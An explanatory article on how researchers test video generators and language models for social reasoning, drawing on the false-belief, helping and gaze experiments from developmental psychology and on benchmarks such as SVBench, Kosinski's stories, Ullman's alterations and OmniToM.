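# Testing whether generative AI models show social reasoning

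## What social reasoning is and how an AI model can be tested for it

Social reasoning means predicting what people will do from their thoughts and desires, their relationships, and the norms of the situation. Psychologists have long studied it in children and apes. AI researchers now borrow their experiments to test generative models, which produce text, images or video on request. Some of the newest tests are for video models.

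*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such tests, gives the example of a girl in tears on a park bench. Her ice cream cone has fallen to the ground, and a woman is close by. Anyone who reads that description connects the tears with the ice cream and half expects the woman to do something about it. If a video model receives the description as its prompt (the text that the user gives the model), it might return a clip that includes all these details but in which the woman gazes across the park until the end. Such a clip has surface plausibility, meaning that it looks real and matches the words. But it is a literal scene, one that shows what the prompt names and leaves out the behaviour that the situation implies. In a different clip, the woman looks from the cone to the girl, goes over and crouches beside her. The prompt doesn't include these actions, so the model has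 supplied them.

A single clip in which the woman does nothing proves little, because some adults do ignore crying strangers, and Peng and colleagues write only that people expect the woman *may* comfort the girl. Stronger evidence would come from a model that repeatedly leaves the woman idle across many scenes in which most people would expect her to act.

### Beliefs, desires and the rest

A man stands at his front door patting his coat pockets. He has a desire, which is a state of affairs that someone wants: he wants to be indoors. He has a belief, which is whatever someone takes to be true: he thinks the key is in his coat. It may in fact be on the kitchen table, and his belief would then be false. He also has an intention, a course of action that he has settled on, namely to unlock the door. (Desires come cheaper than intentions. He may want a month in Italy and have no plans to go.)

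Social life also involves norms and coordination, which depend on more than one mind. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, for example that they should join a queue at the back. Coordination means fitting one person's actions to another's, as when two people take turns speaking in a conversation.

Beliefs, desires and intentions are invisible, so an onlooker has to infer them from behaviour. The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, argued that nobody can infer them one at a time. An action is evidence of what an agent thinks only on some assumption about what it wants, and vice versa. The man's patting is evidence of a belief about his key if he wants to go in, but of something else if he wants a cigarette. Similarly, the woman by the bench may not have noticed the girl, or she may have noticed and not care. An experimenter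 who wants to test for a belief or a desire therefore has to pin down the other.

### Where "theory of mind" comes from

Bennett was commenting on *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, the paper that gave the field its main term. In it, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. The psychologist Leslie (1994), who credits them with coining the term, uses it for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states.

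The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with many years of laboratory training. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, outside the bars with a box in the way, or outside the bars with a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that she could not infer the answer from his behaviour. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

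Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not decide between several explanations. They could rule out that Sarah was just matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every object appeared in every scene. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without considering what the man wanted. Or she might have picked what she would do in his place. To test this last explanation, they filmed the problems again with two actors, her favourite trainer and a man she showed no affection for, and added photographs of failures and mishaps. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite and twice out of eight for the other man. So she was not simply picking what she would do herself, but her choices now look more like what she wanted to happen to each man than what she expected him to do.

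The familiar-sequence explanation is harder to rule out, and it matters for AI. A video model has trained on a lot of footage, and its task resembles Sarah's in that it receives the set-up of a scene and has to supply what comes next.

### The Sally-Anne test

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts that several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a gap in its method. Correctly predicting what someone will do isn't evidence of thinking about that person's mind if the facts alone lead to the same prediction. Bennett suggested changing the facts without the actor knowing, for example by letting the chimpanzee see someone turn the key while the man is looking elsewhere. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this principle. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985),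 in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, then adapted it for autistic children, and their version, described next, became the standard one.

1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
3. While Sally is away, Anne takes the marble from the basket and puts it in her box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.
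5. Control questions check that the child knows where the marble is now and remembers where it was at the start.

The right answer is the basket. Of the children Baron-Cohen and his colleagues tested, 23 of 27 without a diagnosis gave it, as did 12 of 14 with Down's syndrome and 4 of 20 with autism. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies of tests like this one and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Children who couldn't follow the story would guess and be right about half the time. Younger children score below that because they tend to say Sally will look in the box, where the marble really is.

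Psychologists call this a false-belief task because passing it requires predicting that a person will act on a belief that is no longer true. The belief has to be false because, if Anne left the marble alone, a model could answer correctly by giving the marble's actual location, without considering anyone's beliefs.

| How the child predicts | Marble stays in the basket | Anne moves the marble to the box |
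| --- | --- | --- |
| From what Sally believes | Basket | Basket |
| From where the marble is | Basket | Box |

If the marble stays where Sally left it, a child who thinks about what Sally believes and a child who thinks only about where the marble is will give the same answer, so the experimenter can't tell them apart. Their answers differ only when Sally is wrong about where the marble is. The same applies to testing any AI model, whether it has to say where Sally goes or show it.

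Even so, the test measures more than theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that the child must follow two characters through a story, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Saxe (2008), in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, describes a control that makes similar demands without involving anyone's belief. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of her ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Children with autism pass this test but fail the belief version, which suggests that beliefs in particular give them trouble. Bloom and German note that ordinary three-year-olds fail both, so their wrong answers may come from a general difficulty in setting aside how things are.

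Bloom and German conclude that failing the test need not reveal much about a child's concepts, but that passing it does. For an AI model, even passing is doubtful evidence, because many textbooks and web pages retell the Sally-Anne story with its answer, and the model may have learned the answer along with the story.

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what somebody else believes. For example, if Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her, Sally knows that the marble is in the box. But Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket, so she will expect Sally to look there. Premack and Woodruff set such nested cases aside for the chimpanzee, and remarked that about four levels are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

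### What the models take in and put out

A language model takes in text and returns text. A vision-language model takes in images or video as well as text, and also returns text. For example, given a clip of the park bench and the question of why the girl is crying, it writes an answer. Researchers can test vision-language models for social reasoning, and can also use them instead of human raters to score generated clips.

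A text-to-video generator works from a written description alone and has to fill in everything the description leaves open, such as the colour of a bench or what a woman does with her hands. An image-to-video generator animates a starting picture, guided by a text. This is useful for experiments because the picture fixes who is present and where things are, so two clips can begin from an identical scene while the text changes a single detail, such as what one character believes.

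### Answering, depicting and acting

Generative AI models can respond to a social test by answering a question about a scene, depicting what happens in it, or taking part in it.

Having the model answer questions is the oldest method and the easiest to mark. The answer to "Where will Sally look?" is right or wrong, and the experimenter can also ask about second-order beliefs, which would be hard to show on film. According to Peng and colleagues, most earlier research on social intelligence in video also took this form, with models watching and interpreting clips that people had made. The weakness is that asking where Sally will look reveals that her view is important. A correct answer shows that a model can make the right inference when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked.

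In a depiction test, a video generator receives the description of the bench without any question about the girl's feelings or the woman's intentions. If the woman responds, the model has produced the response without being asked for it, and has also had to show it as a glance and a movement at the right moment. The result is ambiguous, however. The model may show the woman helping because it inferred that the girl was distressed, or because adults near crying children usually comfort them in its training footage. If the woman does nothing, the model may have failed to make the inference, or made it but been unable to animate the response. Scoring is also harder, because a scene of comforting can be right in many ways and there is no reference clip to compare it with.

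Bennett also noted that Sarah's choices were hard to interpret because nobody knew whether she took her task to be predicting what the man would do or picking what she would like to see. The same problem arises with a video generator, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the user wants a picture of what the words say or of what would happen next. A literal scene is a good answer to the first request but a poor answer to the second.

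His own suggestion was to put the chimpanzee in a situation where her best move depends on what a partner is about to do. How she pursues her own goals will then show what she predicts, and there are no photographs or assigned task for her to misunderstand. Small children already pass a similar test. In an experiment that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or away. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to its place if the parent had been away, even though nobody had asked them what the parent knew.

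Tests of action have an AI model choose moves in a game or a shared task with a human or artificial partner. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting or reporting another's mental state or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing one's own actions well based on that state or behaviour. Only tests of action can measure functional theory of mind. But a model may do well because a fixed habit happens to suit most partners, or because its partner does all the adjusting. It may also do badly because it planned poorly, even though it read its partner correctly.

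Depiction matters because some developers want to use video generators as simulators of the world. Mistakes about how people behave could then do harm that they wouldn't do in a film. OpenAI called its report *Video generation models as world simulators*, and the idea is that a model that can continue any scene realistically could stand in for the world. If engineers trained a delivery robot in a simulated street where pedestrians step aside for vehicles they cannot have seen, the robot would learn to expect this of real pedestrians, which would be dangerous. *MindWorldBench* (2026), a test of whether characters in generated video act on their mental states, cites the OpenAI report, and its results give some grounds for concern. The eleven image-to-video models tested did relatively well on visual quality and commonsense plausibility, but substantially worse at making characters act on their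 intentions and at keeping the state of the scene consistent.

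## The psychology experiments the tests borrow

SVBench consists of thirty paradigms, which are established psychology experiments, each with a set-up and a behaviour that counts as passing. Peng and colleagues sort them into seven dimensions of social reasoning. The benchmark's main results come from the fifteen paradigms that fit into a clip of five to ten seconds, about the longest most video generators could make at the time. The other fifteen need several events in a row, and Peng and colleagues tried them only on three generators built for longer videos.

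| Dimension | Short tasks | Long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental-state reasoning | None | Sally-Anne; Smarties; how a thing looks from someone else's position; who knows what after looking; intentional or accidental action |
| Goal-directed action | Reaching around an obstacle; choosing a tool | Köhler's stick; Gergely's head-touch; failed attempts |
| Joint attention and perspective | Gaze following; understanding pointing; attending to an object together | Whether someone else can see a thing |
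| Social coordination | Taking turns; leading and following | Carrying something together; pedestrians avoiding collisions |
| Emotion and prosocial behaviour | Catching another's emotion; instrumental helping; empathic concern; costly helping | None |
| Social norms and spacing | Personal space; queueing; dominant posture | None |
| Multi-agent strategy | Helping based on what the other person sees | Competing for resources; detecting deception; responding to a broken norm; solving a problem when each person knows different things |

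All five tests of mental-state reasoning, including Sally-Anne, are in the long column because they take time to set up. The main SVBench results therefore include no false-belief task. The closest short task is helping based on what the other person sees.

Peng and colleagues chose the thirty paradigms by four criteria. First, the scene has to be clear from visible action alone, without dialogue. Second, at least two agents have to interact, though they may be animals or cartoon characters. Third, the paradigm has to rest on "a robust, replicable finding from developmental or comparative psychology" (comparative psychology studies differences between species), and viewers have to be able to see the behaviour that counts as passing. Fourth, it must be possible to make the scene easier or harder, for instance by adding or removing cues (visible signs of a mental state, such as a glance).

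Several of the thirty don't meet these criteria. Köhler's stick task, in which a chimpanzee rakes in food that it can't reach by hand, needs only one animal. Judging by the sources that Peng and colleagues cite, about half of the short tasks come from research on adults, which is neither developmental nor comparative. Two of the long tasks don't come from experiments. The task on competing for resources comes from an economic theory of fairness by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and the one on avoiding collisions comes from a physics model that uses "social forces" to move simulated pedestrians. Neither source describes a test that somebody passed or failed, though a video generator may well need to get such scenes right.

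### The Smarties tube

In the Smarties task, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, then asks either what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened or what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. The right answer to both questions is Smarties. Many three-year-olds say pencils, even when the question is about what they thought a moment ago.

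In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) tested whether such young children go wrong because they forget the facts, don't see why anybody would expect sweets in the tube, or misunderstand the question. The younger three-year-olds still had trouble when they remembered the facts, and when the experimenters spelled out the expectation and made the question harder to misread. Perner and his colleagues concluded that these children cannot yet treat one statement as both true and false, here true in someone's mind and false of the tube.

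The basic result has held up well. In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) pooled 91 papers and datasets and separately analysed data from more than 1,200 children tested in a single laboratory. Children improved between three and four on both questions. Wellman and colleagues found a similar trend for false-belief tasks in general, across several countries and many versions of the task. It is less clear which question is easier. Perner's team found that children did better with their own earlier belief, another early study found the reverse, and Wellman's team found no significant difference. In Sobel's analyses, three-year-olds did better with their own belief and older children with other people's.

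How many children pass at a given age also depends on how the experimenter tells the story. Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts designed a task with Duplo toys that interrupts the child's view of events as little as possible. According to Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012), 80% of their three-year-olds passed it, but only 22.7% passed the Smarties task. Buttelmann and colleagues (2014) note that several studies claim that one-year-olds understand false beliefs. Those studies use no verbal questions, and psychologists disagree about what they measure.

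The version with the excellent record is awkward to use in a video benchmark because it depends on a spoken question, which a silent clip can't include. A correct video might show a boy who has never looked inside the tube tipping it over his cupped hand and staring when pencils slide out. That would show his false belief about the contents. It's hard to see how a clip could also show his mistake about his own earlier belief, because that only comes out when somebody asks him.

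### Unfinished actions

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, designed a test for children too young to answer questions. He tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, using five objects he had made for the purpose. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough. Another was a string of beads with a cylinder to drop them into.

The first group watched an adult carry out the intended action with each object. The second watched him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and the beads fell beside the cylinder. He didn't grimace or say anything about failing. In the two control groups, the adult either handled the objects without an apparent aim or gave no demonstration. Each child then had twenty seconds with each object.

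Children who had seen only failures carried out the intended action in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it done (76%). Children in the two control groups did so in 20% and 24% of trials. Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to sixty more children. Half watched a person's hand slip off it, and half watched mechanical pincers make the same movements. Sixty percent of the children who saw the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. He concluded that children of this age understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

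Other psychologists have reproduced the main result, but not all accept his explanation. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, report that Bellagamba and Tomasello found the same thing at eighteen months, though twelve-month-olds rarely completed the actions. Huang and her co-authors suspected that children might work out what to do from the objects alone. When beads brush the rim of a cylinder, a child can see where they would fit without considering what the adult intends. So they added two conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions and the children saw only how the objects looked before and after. In the other, the children saw the relevant parts touch. Over the full twenty seconds, children in both conditions completed as many actions as those who had watched the failed attempts.

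In *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, autistic children completed actions that an experimenter had tried and failed to do as often as other children did, whereas most autistic children in the original Sally-Anne experiment failed. The two tests evidently make different demands, which is another reason not to treat the first as an easier version of the second. A video generator's success on one would therefore be weak evidence that it would succeed on the other.

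A correct video of a failed attempt might show a toddler watching a woman try to drop beads into a jar and miss, then putting them in the jar himself. If he dropped them beside the jar as she did, he would be copying her movements without recognizing her goal.

It's unclear whether Peng and colleagues adapted Gergely's head-touch experiment for the benchmark, which is also about imitation, or the experiment they cite, which tested whether six-month-olds see goals in the movements of inanimate objects. In the head-touch experiment, an adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Infants copied this more often when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself, as though they assumed that an adult with free hands must have a reason for using her head. A later experiment with a different action found a similar pattern at twelve months. Critics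 have a more mundane explanation. They argue that infants need their hands on the table to lean over the lamp, and so find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are on the table too.

### Helping with a dropped marker

Instrumental helping means helping somebody with a practical problem rather than comforting them. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 eighteen-month-olds with a man who kept having practical problems. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines.

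Each of the ten problems had a control version that looked much the same but gave the child no reason to step in. In one, the man threw the marker down on purpose. In another, he bumped against the doors while trying to put the magazines on top of the cabinet. Each child saw five problems and five controls. In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once.

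The children also helped quickly. The man looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then began to glance at the child, and after twenty seconds mentioned the problem aloud ("My marker!"). In 84% of cases, the child helped within the first ten seconds. Three young chimpanzees, all raised by humans, fetched things that their caretaker was reaching for but didn't help reliably with other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand.

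A later summary, Warneken (2009), dates the start of this kind of helping to at least fourteen months, again in tasks with matched controls. It comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent check.

Peng and colleagues describe a scene much like these tasks, in which an adult drops a clothespin, fails to pick it up, and points at it while looking at a toddler. In a correct video, the toddler would fetch it. The pointing makes this scene easier than the original experiment, where most of the help came before the man had even looked at the child.

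The more serious difference is that Peng and colleagues don't describe a matched control for any of their scenes. If a video generator had learned from its training footage that toddlers pick up whatever falls on the floor, it would pass the clothespin task every time. To detect this, an experimenter would also have to request a clip in which the adult throws the clothespin away on purpose, and check whether the toddler still brings it back. Warneken and Tomasello couldn't have ruled out the same explanation for their infants without their control scenes.

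### Gaze, distance and queues

For gaze following, Peng and colleagues describe a boy watching a woman as she turns to look at a red toy on the floor. In a correct video, the boy looks at the toy too.

Their source is a 1998 experiment by Chris Kelland Friesen and Alan Kingstone. Adults saw a simple drawing of a face whose eyes pointed left, right or straight ahead, then responded to a letter that appeared on one side. They responded faster when the eyes pointed towards the letter, even though they knew that the eyes did not predict where it would be. Friesen and Kingstone called this reflexive orienting. If following a gaze is a reflex, a person can do it without thinking about what the other sees or wants, and a clip in which the boy looks at the toy need not involve social reasoning either.

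Research on infants separates the two more clearly. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a 2024 review, reports that children aged ten to eighteen months can follow a humanoid robot's gaze. But twelve-month-olds expect an object to appear where a person looks, not where a robot does. A harder video test might therefore hide the toy behind a box and check whether the boy leans over to see what the woman is looking at.

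The tests take the idea of personal space from *The Hidden Dimension*, a 1966 book by the anthropologist Edward Hall. Hall observed and interviewed adults, most of them middle-class people from the northeastern United States, and sorted the distances they kept into four zones. The intimate zone extended to about 45 centimetres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.7 metres, with the public zone beyond that. In a correct video, a stranger would sit at the far end of a nearly empty bench, and a person crowded by a stranger would edge away.

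Hall's work included no task with a right answer, and he warned that people in other cultures stand at different distances. A clip of two strangers standing close together might be wrong if set in Boston but right elsewhere. The prompt also has to specify that they are strangers, since friends stand closer.

For queueing, Peng and colleagues cite a 1970 article by the psychologist Leon Mann about very long waiting lines and the rules that develop in them. In a correct clip, a newcomer presumably walks to the back. That is a safe expectation, but Mann's article is a survey of queueing customs, so there is no single result to replicate. The source for dominant posture is weaker still, because it is a study of people's *beliefs* about how the powerful hold themselves, and a video that matched those beliefs could simply be reproducing a stereotype.

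### What changes when the experiment becomes a clip

In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, a man dropped a marker out of reach and the child decided how to respond. A video generator has to produce the whole scene, including the man, the marker and the child. If it shows the man reaching the marker himself, nobody needs help, and the clip fails before the child can act. The children in the experiment couldn't fail this way because the experimenter controlled the set-up.

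Children also take these tests from their own point of view. In the Smarties task, they have themselves been wrong about what is in the tube, and in Sally-Anne they have to set aside what they know about the marble's location to say where Sally will look. A video generator's prompt describes the entire scene from outside, including whatever the characters don't know. Its task is closer to a playwright's than a child's, because a playwright needs to know what Sally believes but may never have held a false belief like hers.

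Motives also change when the test is given to a video generator. Warneken and Tomasello point out that helping requires both understanding the other person's goal and being willing to make the effort. Only the understanding could carry over to a video generator, because the generator gives up nothing when it shows a character making a great sacrifice to help. A character who does nothing is therefore not evidence that the model is selfish.

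For these reasons, a score on SVBench cannot be read as a developmental age. A video generator that scores 80% on helping is not equivalent to an eighteen-month-old toddler, because the percentages measure different things. Meltzoff's 80% was the share of trials in which ten children completed an action, and they only had to pick up a toy and use it, whereas a generator's score depends partly on how well it can draw hands.

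The order of difficulty also differs from the order in which children develop these abilities. Children finish other people's failed actions at eighteen months and pass the Smarties task at around four, but SVBench classes both as long tasks. It classes queueing, which Mann studied in adults, as a short one. Peng and colleagues divided the tasks by how much has to happen on screen, so a model could do well on all the short tasks and still fail at something most toddlers can do.

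## Testing language models with stories about beliefs

The Smarties and Sally-Anne tests take too long to show in most video clips, but either fits in a paragraph of text. Researchers therefore tried such stories on language models first, and their arguments over the results shaped how people now design these tests.

### Forty new stories

Language models' training data probably includes the classic false-belief stories, so Kosinski (2023) used forty new ones in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote twenty modeled on the Smarties task and twenty modeled on the Sally-Anne task. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside.

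The model then completes two sentences, with its memory wiped in between. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___. The right ending is "popcorn", which checks that the model has followed the facts. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ___, and the right ending is "chocolate".

In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, the main character of every story held a false belief. GPT-3-davinci-003, released three months earlier, solved 90% of the tasks. But it could have done so by following a crude rule, such as assuming that people in stories believe whatever a label says. After critics and reviewers objected, Kosinski revised the stories and added three controls to each. In the controls for Sam's story, she looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He also swapped the popcorn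 and the chocolate in all four versions. Each task then had eight versions with two sentences to complete in each, and a model had to complete all sixteen correctly to get credit.

Davinci-003 dropped to 60% on the revised stories and to 20% when the scoring included the controls. GPT-4 dropped much less, from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the Smarties tasks and 60% of the Sally-Anne tasks.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds in the studies that Wellman's team pooled. The comparison is loose, because those children didn't have to get sixteen answers right to earn a point. Someone who guessed between two endings each time would solve one task in 65,536. If GPT-4's mistakes were independent, it would need to get about 98% of individual answers right to solve 75% of the tasks (0.98 to the power of 16 is about 0.72). Its mistakes probably cluster in a few difficult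 stories, so the true figure may be lower, but it still got more than 75% of individual answers right.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 Sam's story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, the model predicted that she would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate when the false label appeared, and became certain after the sentence in which she doesn't look inside. A reader keeping track of what Sam knew would change their prediction in the same way.

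### A transparent bag

Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski's first version within the month, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He kept Sam, the popcorn and the false label, but added that the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. Davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, still gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

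| How the model predicts Sam's belief | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From what Sam can see and read | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| From similar stories, in which the label fools people | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| From what is in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |

A model that works out what Sam can see gives the same answer as one that recalls how such stories usually go when the bag is opaque, but a different answer when it is transparent. The transparent bag isn't enough by itself, because a model that ignores Sam and reports the contents would also get that story right. Only a model that works out what Sam can see gets both stories right.

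The change can be as small as one word. In another of Kosinski's stories, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". If the experimenter inserts "transparent" before "container", Anna should expect ice cream instead of jam. A model that gives the same answer to both versions isn't using what Anna can see.

The model also gave wrong answers after Ullman's other changes. It gave a high probability to Sam believing that the bag held chocolate even when she couldn't read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a story like Sally-Anne, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark, rather than John, thought the cat was, the model gave the basket a 99% probability.

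Some of the results depended on small details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, the model was wrong about what Sam believes but narrowly right when completing a sentence about what she loves eating (58% popcorn). Ullman had at first reported a failure on both, and traced the difference to a stray double space in his prompt. If an extra space can change the answer, the model is unlikely to be tracking what Sam knows reliably. But it also means that results from a single wording, including failures, are weak evidence.

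Ullman and Kosinski disagree about how much a few failures matter. Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would give it 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the answers. Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the forty stories, which can't show how often a model goes wrong.

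### From examples to a dataset

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, set out to measure how often this happens. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's posture.) They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, along with versions in which the label is correct, for a total of 183 questions.

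When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the models were consistently answering according to the label. They attributed a false belief to Anna that she had no reason to hold, which is the opposite of the three-year-olds' mistake.

Shapira and colleagues also ran fifteen models on six kinds of social task and compared each score with a baseline of always giving the most common answer. One model reached 96% on a set of problems about two triangles and a circle that move around like people. On stories about faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful or awkward without realising it, even the best model scored below the baseline.

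Models tended to do better on older datasets. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers write harder questions as models improve. Older questions have also had more time to enter training data.

### GPT-4 against people

The largest comparison with people came a year later, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024). Its five tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. About fifty people took each test, and each model took it fifteen times in separate chats.

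People and models got nearly all the false-belief stories right. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and worse on faux pas. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new items, and GPT-4 did no worse on those. It can't have memorised the wording of the new items, although their plots followed the same pattern as the published ones.

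Caution explained GPT-4's result on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to reply that this wasn't stated in the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

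LLaMA2-70B was the worst model on most of the other tests, but it scored higher than people on the original question. The correct answer to that question was always no, and further tests suggested that the model tended to answer that characters don't know things. A story in which Lisa had helped choose the curtains would have revealed this tendency, because the correct answer would have been yes.

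On *ToMBench*, another benchmark from 2024, GPT-4 again did better than people on false beliefs. Over the whole range of social tasks, though, it scored 75.3% and people scored 86.1%, so false-belief stories were evidently among the easier tasks for it.

### What a failure on an altered story means

Critics of Ullman's method argue that his altered stories also test attention and general knowledge, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Kosinski makes this argument about the stories with transparent containers. He compares them to an intelligence test question that poor children failed because they had never heard the word "regatta".

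The best evidence for the objection comes from people. Ullman had assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested the GPT models and 757 people on stories with similar changes. The models did badly, and the people also failed on half of the changed stories. Those people presumably had a theory of mind, but they may have missed a detail in a familiar plot or not stopped to think about what a person can see through glass.

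In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out where GPT-4 went wrong. They took fourteen stories with a transparent container, spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time, and ran each version twenty times.

| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
| --- | --- |
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
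| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside of" it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and "recognizes what it says" | 27% |
| She looks and "visualizes what is inside" | 56% |
| She looks and "recognizes what is inside" | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion, at least for GPT-4. Saying that Anna recognises what is inside improved the results a lot. The near-identical sentence about recognising what the label says did not, so the improvement can't be due to the extra length or to the word "recognizes". Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails to make the common-sense inference that somebody who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it contains.

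That only partly excuses the failure. Inferring what people know from what they see is a central part of theory of mind, and a story that says Anna recognises what is inside nearly states her belief. GPT-4 could use the belief once the story supplied it, but hadn't inferred it from what Anna could see. Some of Ullman's other changes don't involve transparency. In one, Sam's friend tells her about the popcorn, and in another, Mark moves the cat himself. Poor attention could still explain the failures on those versions.

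Researchers could adapt Saxe's photograph control, described earlier for children, to separate the explanations. They would ask the model what a photograph of the transparent bag would show inside it. If the model answers "chocolate", it has trouble with transparency or with following the story. If it answers "popcorn" but says that Sam expects chocolate, it has trouble working out what Sam believes.

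A failure on an altered story is therefore good evidence that the model didn't solve the original by a general method of tracking what people know, but much weaker evidence that it can't reason about beliefs at all. Ullman also doesn't think that passing would settle whether it can, because people judge a mind partly by the process behind its answers.

### Where models stand in 2026

Recent tests require more than a single right answer. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list the facts of a story and everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob can't think that, because he didn't see her move it.

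The benchmark covers 895 stories from *ToMBench*, with 22,343 facts and beliefs in the reference lists. A model's score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of its list that matches the reference and R is the share of the reference that it found. The score is high only if both P and R are high. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100, though it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly while saying that a character knew about something that happened in their absence.

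The score of 61.6 should be treated with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 when compared with human-written ones on a trial set. GPT-5 did the marking, and when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with a Llama model, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The more informative result is that the models listed the facts of a story more reliably than the characters' beliefs. They also had trouble tracking who knows what, and correctly labelled beliefs as private, shared or public only 56% to 75% of the time.

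*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games instead of stories to compare 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models. "Mentalization" here means inferring what others believe and intend in order to guide one's own choices, so the games test functional rather than literal theory of mind. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player was always the employee and had to outguess a program that took into account how its own choices would influence the player. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because language models are biased towards certain moves in the ordinary game.

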